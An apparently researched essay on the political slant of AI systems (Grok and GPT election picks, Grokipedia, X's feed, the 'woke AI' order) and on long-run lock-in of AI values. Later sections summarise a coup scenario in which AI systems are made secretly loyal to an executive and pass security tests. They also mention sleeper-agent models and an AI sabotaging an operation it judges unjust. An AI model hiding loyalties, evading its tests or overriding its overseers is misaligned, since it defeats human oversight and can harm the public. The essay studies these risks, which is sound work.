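| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT picked the Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 66 percent. News reports gave the figures as 97 and 92 percent, which count only answers that named a major-party candidate. Both models' picks often didn't match local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

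Grok's preference for Republicans depended on its searches. With search turned off and the candidates listed by name and party, it refused to pick a candidate all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT refused all three times in 43. With search on, Grok's results included posts on X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the website of Turning Point Action, a pro-Trump group, in 23 percent. GPT relied more on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

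This means an owner could also affect a chatbot's answers indirectly. A company that owns both a chatbot and a social network has commercial reasons to connect them, and if conservatives are more prominent on the network, the chatbot's answers may move right without anyone asking for that. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of the Grok requests, so xAI may have guided the answers more directly.

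OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so few voters would have seen these recommendations. Earlier, in November 2025, Grok had given the opposite kind of advice, telling a writer for the conservative site PJ Media that it would vote for Proposition 50, a redistricting plan backed by California Democrats (PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025)). That is only one conversation, but it fits the other signs that Grok moved right after 2025.

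### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Its text is the same for every reader, unlike a chatbot's answers, and Wikipedia provides a natural comparison. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of American politicians in the two encyclopedias in February 2026 and again five days after the November midterms.

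They scored every sentence of at least five words with a program that classifies political text. The program estimates the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. From these they calculated two numbers:

lean = average probability of a conservative author − average probability of a liberal author

lean shift = lean on Grokipedia − lean on Wikipedia

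Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a strict abortion law in 2019. Wikipedia describes this neutrally, while Grokipedia's equivalent sentence introduces him as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program put the probability of a conservative author close to 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and close to 1 for Grokipedia's. DeWine's whole biography had a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, and the shift of 0.126 equals the Republican average.

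| Biographies in February 2026 | Number | Share that shifted right | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican politicians | 572 | 89% | 0.126 |
| Democratic politicians | 590 | 53% | 0.001 |
| All matched people, including non-politicians | 98,013 | not given | 0.002 |

Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans contain more sentences that sound conservative, but no more that sound liberal. Its biographies of Democrats contain more of both, and the two increases cancel out, so Grokipedia does not make every biography sound more conservative overall. The November results for the same politicians were almost identical.

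Koch and Posztos found that a politician's own ideology explains most of this pattern. They used DW-NOMINATE, a score based on votes in Congress that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), and fitted this line to 1,022 politicians:

lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The researchers conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideology instead of favouring a party. It shifts a very liberal Democrat at −0.6 left by about 0.07 and a conservative Republican at +0.5 right by about 0.18. The shift is zero near −0.3. Many Democrats lie on each side of that point, so their shifts cancel out, while almost all Republicans lie to the right of it and so shift right.

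That describes the line's slope well, but not its starting point. A politician with a perfectly centrist record still shifts right by 0.067, about half as much as the average Republican. The method cannot show whether this is because Grokipedia leans right or Wikipedia leans left.

Koch and Posztos looked for Musk's influence by examining Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000. The average shift was 0.172 for 27 of these candidates and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from −0.039 to 0.072. xAI also did not edit the articles about the Musk-backed candidates more often during the campaign.

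This makes it unlikely that xAI gave Musk's candidates large favours, although the test could have missed small ones. The test also does not show whether Musk's general outlook shaped the encyclopedia. An owner who wanted reference articles to be friendlier to conservatives would have no reason to single out candidates his committee supported.

The program also cannot always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing his views. An article that explains a conservative's positions at length will score as more conservative even if its author is neutral, although the result held among articles about as long as Wikipedia's. The researchers did not ask other models to write the same biographies, so any language model might write this way.

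An earlier analysis, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), found that Grokipedia cited fewer high-quality sources than Wikipedia did in articles about members of Congress and the British Parliament. Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, mentioned criticism that he had failed to prosecute the sex offender Jimmy Savile. Musk had made this accusation, but politicians had made it years earlier, so Grokipedia could have drawn it from sources other than Musk.

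### X's feed under Musk

The best experiment on X took place in the summer of 2023, after Musk bought the company but a year before he endorsed Trump. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend seven weeks on either the "For you" feed, which an algorithm selects, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, assigning the feeds at random. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

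Among users who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

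The experiment shows that the feed can influence opinion, but not that Musk made the feed conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Showing Musk's effect would require the same measurement before and after his purchase. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) provides a starting point, because it reports an audit from the 2022 midterms, just before he made major changes. The audit found that the algorithm's partisan effects were small compared with those of whom people followed.

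Later audits found larger effects. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used posts from real users' feeds soon after Musk bought Twitter, and found that the algorithm gave his account far more exposure than the chronological feed did. Accounts he replied to or reposted also gained exposure, while left-leaning accounts lost it. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that the accounts appearing most often in the default feed belonged to Musk, the American far-right broadcaster Alex Jones, and two politicians from the far-right AfD, which Musk supported.

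By 2026, the algorithmic feed showed left-leaning users over 22 percent more right-leaning content than their chronological feed did, and showed right-leaning users 17 percent less left-leaning content, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026).

An algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction could produce much of this without any political instruction. The same 2026 audit found that X's algorithm amplified toxic posts by 39 percent, and a reply from Musk brings any account a great deal of attention. Musk may have moved the feed to the right mostly by changing who uses X and by posting constantly. The audits used different methods, so their figures do not show a trend.

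### Models from companies whose leaders courted Trump

Several technology leaders besides Musk sought Trump's favour, so their models offer a second test. Researchers at Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and compared the Political Compass results with those from 2024. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. ChatGPT and Meta's Llama still leaned left, while Gemini and the newest version of Claude mostly refused to answer.

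The Washington Post's test in June 2026 had similar results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and government health insurance for everyone. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often.

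| Company | Its leaders' politics | Slant of its model in recent tests |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk financed Republicans | The most conservative in most tests |
| OpenAI | Altman sought access to Trump; Greg Brockman financed Republicans | Among the most left-leaning |
| Google | Pichai sought access | Mostly balanced, or refuses |
| Anthropic | Amodei supported Harris | Often refuses or gives both sides |
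| Meta | Zuckerberg sought access | Left-leaning in 2025 |

In these tests, OpenAI's model is to the left of Anthropic's, whereas it should be well to the right if leaders' politics determined a model's slant. OpenAI's model almost always recommended Democrats when Convovo forced it to choose, even while OpenAI's Brockman was financing Republicans.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was working to remove the bias. That August, as part of a legal settlement, it took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on the subject. But Brookings found no clear shift that year, so the effort was ineffective, too recent to detect, or aimed at something the quizzes do not measure.

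The companies dispute some of these findings. OpenAI could not reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic replied that 30 words leave too little room for context. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 was 30 percent less biased than the company's earlier models and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. The second figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it reveals little about how ChatGPT handles political questions.

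Training data probably explains much of the leftward lean common among AI models. Brookings notes that a large share of the data comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. Human ratings are another possible source, since people may rank liberal answers higher. Nobody has shown that executives asked for this lean.

Gab, a right-wing social network, openly set out to build a conservative model, Arya, but whether it succeeded depends on the test. Brookings found Arya the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the multiple-choice quizzes. On the Post's open questions, however, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

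In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) argue that makers' ideology influences their models. They asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and scored how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different parts of the world made different moral judgements, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. But the study compares whole companies and countries. Chinese and American models differ in their training text, their makers' laws and their staff, so the comparison cannot isolate the influence of one owner.

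### The order against "woke AI"

Government pressure could also move models to the right, and it would look much like the influence of a pro-Trump owner. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Brookings quotes examples of ideological bias from the order, including "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", so the order defines neutrality largely as the absence of left-wing ideas.

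The order applies only to models the government buys, but training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so companies might find it easier to change the version everyone uses. Companies can also comply more easily by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the order's requirements into contracts.

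No large company seems to have lost its government business because of the order. In August and September 2025, the agency that handles federal purchasing made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, even though most of their models leaned left. Trump later banned Anthropic after a dispute over military uses, not political slant.

Companies paid more attention to neutrality after the order. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that autumn. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the order, refused to answer political quiz questions that its predecessor had answered. Anthropic may have been responding to the order, but a company that wanted to avoid offending customers would do the same. Hall told the Post that people in his study preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views.

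In a speech in Alabama on December 1, 2026, JD Vance argued that the people who build AI will push their own politics into its answers. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) replies that Musk is the one owner who has been caught doing this.

The order cannot explain Grok's first turn to the right, because xAI made those changes in early July 2025, before Trump signed it. It applied equally to OpenAI, whose model still leaned left a year later. The order may have helped make refusals and two-sided answers more common, but there is little sign that it made the main chatbots conservative.

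### What one owner's case can support

The argument that Musk influenced Grok rests both on the match between his politics and its answers and on the timing of changes to those answers. He publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them, and the changes followed within days. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version answered with low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The Times also had an approximate control group in the version without the public prompt.

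Musk's case is a much weaker guide to other companies. He owns the company, holds strong opinions about its model's answers and has no board that could stop him. Zuckerberg has similar power but has shown less interest in using it this way, and Altman and Amodei have less power. Musk's record shows that an owner can change a model's politics, but not how often owners will want to. His repeated attempts also show that doing so precisely is difficult, even for someone with complete control.

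Political slant is also only a small part of a model's values. Tests with American party questions do not measure whether a model is honest, whether it treats users equally, or whose instructions it follows. In Timoneda's study, Grok condemned Nazism as firmly as every other system did. On climate change, however, its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus, compared with 9.64 when it had no information about the user. Giving people less accurate answers because of their politics would be a problem even in a model whose average position was exactly in the centre.

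Slant tests also don't detect whether a model defers to its owner. A model that looks up its owner's opinions will change its answers when he changes his mind, while a model that is simply conservative will not. Researchers could use Musk's statement on November 18, 2026, that he is "not MAGA" to tell the two apart, by repeating the Convovo questions or Timoneda's conversations with the version of Grok available before that date and with later ones. This would require xAI to keep the older version online, and Grok 3 is already unavailable for new tests.

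## Arguments about the long-run values of advanced AI

xAI changed Grok's political answers within days by editing its instructions, and it could change them back just as fast. The slant of a present-day chatbot is therefore a poor reason to worry about the distant future. The concern is about later systems that could outperform people at most work and run much of the economy, the government and the armed forces. The argument that a few technology leaders' politics could permanently shape such systems has four premises.

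1. A few companies will build AI systems with decisive influence over the world.
2. The leaders of those companies can set the systems' values.
3. The leaders' political commitments will guide their choice of values.
4. The result will be very hard to undo.

The four premises are not independent. If one company got far ahead of its rivals, its systems would have more influence, its leaders would have more freedom to choose the systems' values, and outsiders would find that choice harder to reverse. It would therefore be a mistake to give each premise even odds and multiply them to get about a 6 percent chance that all four are true.

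### Will a few companies have decisive influence?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that only a few organisations develop the most capable models. That number could fall as costs rise, or if a government merges the projects. The leading company could also pull further ahead once AI does most AI research, because it would be using the best systems to build the next ones.

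The report bases its case for decisive influence on how much work such systems could do. If by 2030 an AI system needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, a company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies. Each could work around the clock, about five times a person's working hours, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The result depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. The range in the report's text starts at millions of copies, and a million would do the work of only about 5 million people.

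AI could also have great influence without outnumbering anyone. The 2026 Forethought essay *AI character is a big deal*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, commandos refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems do such jobs, their values will sometimes determine the outcome.

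But several companies are close competitors, which makes it less likely that any one leader's values will prevail. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the chance of several powers sharing control of transformative AI at 74 percent. If those powers were four companies, the first premise would still hold, but the companies' leaders might disagree with one another.

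*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that rival companies' models, and eventually freely available ones, will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. This would make it harder for one company to dominate but would also let more small groups cause serious political disruption.

### Can leaders set a system's values?

MacAskill and Davidson write that AI companies currently have "major latitude" over AI character, meaning how honest, obedient or cooperative a system is and in which situations. They compare the companies to an employer who chooses the whole world's future workforce from a much wider range of personalities than people have.

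They also set out the best argument against their own view: competition and users will leave companies little choice. Customers may prefer a model that flatters them, and armies won't buy one that refuses to fight. Users can also override a model's character with instructions or further training.

Their best reply is that almost nobody chooses a chatbot for how it would behave in a rare event such as a constitutional crisis, so a company won't lose customers over how it decides its chatbot should behave in one. This is convincing, and such a crisis is also when a system's political values would matter most. They add that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character and all have customers.

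But a chief executive does not have the company's full freedom to choose a model's values, because many employees help turn a value document, such as Anthropic's constitution, into the model's behaviour. Even Musk has struggled to get the answers he wants from Grok. Althaus and co-authors suggest that Grok 3 kept naming him as a spreader of disinformation because its training text contained a lot of criticism of him.

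Employees could lose their power to object as AI takes over their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a chief executive might exploit this:

1. The company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation passes the loyalty on to the systems it builds.
4. An army buys one of these systems, which passes its security tests and later helps him to seize power.

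No other person would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations. The first step is also partly under way. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). As AI writes more of the code, fewer people may see a suspicious change, although writing code is not the same as deciding what a model should value.

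Forethought recommends that companies audit their models for hidden loyalties, adopt security that protects against even their own senior executives, and give several independent organisations access to their best systems. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but probably not those that a government or a customer enforces. So whether the second premise holds depends partly on what companies and governments do beforehand.

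### Would leaders' politics guide the choice?

The literature contains little about technology leaders' politics. *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, because they have access to the systems. That reason would apply to a chief executive of any party. Althaus and co-authors comment on company leaders only once, writing that some have shown "erratic judgment or questionable character". They name nobody and do not call these leaders fanatics. In the comments on their essay, one co-author also worries about extreme wealth inequality, partly because it could help oligarchs subvert democracy.

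Leaders could also produce a dangerous system for ordinary business reasons, without any political aim. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers want a new AI system to have ethical limits, but managers argue that the limits would make it less productive. The company trains the system to follow any legal instruction, so it would obey an order to put hidden loyalties into its successor if no law forbade this.

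Existing products are also evidence against the third premise, since OpenAI's model leans left even though one of the company's leaders funds Republicans. Grok is the main example that supports the premise. Companies may take more care over the values of a system that runs an army than over a chatbot's opinions on tax, but with such a system their leaders would also face much more pressure from the government.

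That pressure could matter more than the leaders' own views. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. If executives mainly side with whoever holds power, as several seemed to do after the elections of 2024 and 2026, the values of whoever is president at the decisive time will matter more than the executives' own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can resist, but that it faces consequences for doing so.

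### Why the result might be hard to undo

People have often tried and failed to determine the future. Conquerors die, their heirs want different things, and later officials reinterpret their laws. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill addresses the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over time. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He argues that past change came partly from limits that technology could remove.

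His main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. He imagines a dominant power, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and bring disputes to the AGI.
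3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted from their goals.

He compares the last step to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court. One country could use the method at home, or two countries could use it to build a treaty if each could inspect the other's systems, so it would not need a world government.

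MacAskill borrows his definition of lock-in from an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a civilisation's values become locked in when the range of values that might prevail narrows from many to a few. Suppose five sets of values each have a 20 percent chance of prevailing before a war. If one has a 96 percent chance afterwards and the others have 1 percent each, lock-in has happened, even though the favoured values may take decades to spread. Locked-in values could also include rules for changing them, so permanent democracy would be a very different outcome from a permanent tax rate.

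Lock-in could happen without a dictator. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, with preferences that their designers choose. If each generation designs the next to share its morals, it might also preserve its mistakes. A company that wrote a value document with the best intentions could contribute to this as much as one with a political agenda.

He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, argues that longtermism, the school of thought behind much of this work, receives outsized resources because it suits Silicon Valley's ambitions and political activity. That may explain why the arguments get attention, but it does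 not identify an error in them.

None of these mechanisms applies to a current chatbot, which its maker will replace within months. MacAskill and Davidson think early choices could still persist, because users come to expect a certain behaviour, employees resist change, and each generation of AI helps build the next. These effects are probably much weaker than lock-in. Grok's answers have already moved in both directions, and most users can switch to another model.

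### Leaders' views and mass opinion

Political culture could also reach AI through mass opinion, which affects companies through elections, customers and staff.

| | Leaders | Mass opinion |
|---|---|---|
| How it affects AI | Orders to staff, value documents, decisions to release a model | Laws, sales, protests and resignations |
| Usual speed | Days to months | Months to years, though a resignation can act faster |
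| What it affects most | Technical choices and rare situations that few people think about | Visible matters such as jobs, children's safety and data centres |
| If AI replaces workers | Leaders need fewer people's consent | Strikes and refusals lose their force |

The 2026 midterms are a good example of public opinion restraining company leaders. After the Democrats won and voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot, AI companies signalled that they would accept regulation.

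The election was a weaker check on AI's values. Americans were worried about their children, power bills and livelihoods, according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026). A candidate can promise to act on these worries without mentioning what a model should do during a coup. There is no sign that the result made any company rewrite its value document. The election also came two years after Trump's victory, which could be too slow if AI develops quickly.

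Staff can act as a faster check. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how his post alerted millions of people that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, some at 10 or 20 percent. One employee thus turned a specialist debate into a question for lawmakers and investors. But this check depends on companies employing people who can see what is happening and are willing to leave.

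Company leaders also claim to have less freedom than the argument assumes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly feel unable to slow the race safely on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. The claim conveniently excuses them for continuing, but it is also plausible, because a company that stopped alone could lose influence to a less careful rival.

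Technology leaders can also shape the public opinion that is supposed to constrain them. MacAskill and Davidson note that attitudes to nuclear power and the pesticide DDT once changed greatly, and they think opinion about AI's character is just as malleable because few people have considered it. Many people will form their views partly in conversation with AI systems. If those systems encourage users to see AI as a mere tool, the public may not object when companies remove the systems' ethical limits.

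### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue, much as people do for self-driving cars, that once a machine is clearly better at preventing deaths, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical.

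Rival executives had already objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to keep agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, although not all of them welcomed it.

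Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, adds that he distinguished between AI governing people, which he opposes, and AI doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours.

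The evidence about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed people, so it is hard to tell how many hold this view. Amodei had said in February 2026 that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which is compatible with his reply if he meant tasks such as driving. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the reply. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this as one possible future and suggested that the systems' judgements could come from human values. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his past remarks.

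Views on the question did not follow party lines.

| Person | Party politics | View on handing over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Supported Harris | Opposes AI government, favours giving AI many tasks |
| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | Democrat | God gave dominion over the Earth to people, not to robots |
| Dean Ball | Advised Trump's White House on AI | Warns of a "silent consensus" that a handover will happen |
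| Elon Musk | Financed Republicans | Expects people to become "like pet Labradors" |

Moore and Ball are on the same side, although they have worked for opposite parties. Musk's remark is a prediction, not a wish, and he also supports technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei's reply. The companies therefore did not all oppose Anthropic.

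The dispute matters for training because a company has to decide when a model should follow orders. MacAskill and Davidson describe a general who tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. An obedient system does so, while one trained to use its own ethical judgement refuses and reports him. In another of their examples, an AI with good values sabotages a military operation it considers unjust, and the president replaces it with a model that simply follows instructions. Training a model to use its own judgement shifts power from the people who give it orders to the people who chose its values. A technology leader's vote or opinion on taxes is very weak evidence of which kind of model he would choose.

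MacAskill and Davidson suggest that companies write clear rules with help from both parties and test them in public, so that everyone knows beforehand what a system will refuse to do. This would reduce the influence of any one leader's politics if outsiders could verify that the company trained the model on those rules.

### Can politics that changes so quickly be locked in?

Within six years, Musk voted for Biden, financed Trump's party and then distanced himself from it. It seems unlikely that anyone would make such a changeable loyalty permanent.

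Leaders' tendency to change their minds is less reassuring if a single irreversible choice determines AI's values, because that choice might come at a bad moment. Suppose a leader holds a harmful commitment for two years out of ten. A decisive choice made at a random point in that decade has a 20 percent chance of falling within those two years, and changing his mind later would not help. If the outcome instead depends on five generations of AI, one every two years, the commitment would influence only about one of them, and the others could correct it.

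MacAskill's steps for making a constitution permanent seem likely to take a long time, because a dominant power would have to control its police and army and keep its systems working as intended. But he also thinks AGI could compress the development of the relevant technologies into years or decades. He adds that people may become able to edit their own beliefs, and that a political extremist might then prove his loyalty by making his preference for his party irrevocable. This is among the most speculative parts of his argument.

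Political predispositions last longer than alliances, so they are more likely to influence a choice about AI's values that may come years from now. A leader who has admired markets and disliked regulation under three presidents will probably still do so under the next. The 2017 survey is a better guide to these predispositions than endorsements, but its typical respondent has no say over frontier AI.

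### Does party reveal the most dangerous values?

Althaus and co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good "us" and evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They estimate that it was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of them writes that "the values of whoever holds the power" matter most. Someone can support either American party without having any of the three features.

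One argument is that reliable control of AI would make a fanatical leader more dangerous, since an AI that faithfully served Stalin would not produce a good world. Building an AI that follows what its owner would want after careful reflection might not help either, because a fanatic may, on reflection, want to be even more devout.

They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment, and kept the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, and gave answers consistent with this view to two other questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19 to 25 percent. Agreement was modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). Answers to strange hypothetical questions are unreliable, and the samples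 were not representative. Still, the survey measures support for extreme punishment, which campaign donations do not reveal and which would matter greatly if AI could carry out such wishes.

There is little evidence on technology leaders' views of this kind. Founders in 2017 scored low on authoritarianism, but the measure was about raising children. The study of billionaires' tweets shows almost nothing about their commitment to democracy. A better test would be how leaders treat critics and employees who disagree with them, and whether they accept limits on their own power.

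Party can still matter indirectly, because a leader who joins a coalition may help it weaken courts or elections even if he does not intend to. Althaus and co-authors also argue that polarisation increases fanaticism, because each side's extremists confirm the other side's fears. In Germany, Communists and Nazis together won 13 percent of the vote in 1928 and 56 percent by 1933. They stress that Western politics today is nowhere near that point. On this view, a technology leader who stirs up hatred between the parties does harm whichever one he supports.

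A sociologist who commented on the essay objected that danger also comes from confident people who regard their own worldview as rational and good for everyone. The sociologist cited Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, when anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. One of the authors replied that the United States had violated its own principles, and that liberal democracies can correct themselves through elections, courts and a free press. This is a good defence of liberal democracy, but it is less reassuring about AI. A company could sincerely try to give a system liberal values and still get some of them wrong, and lock-in would remove the means of correcting the mistake.
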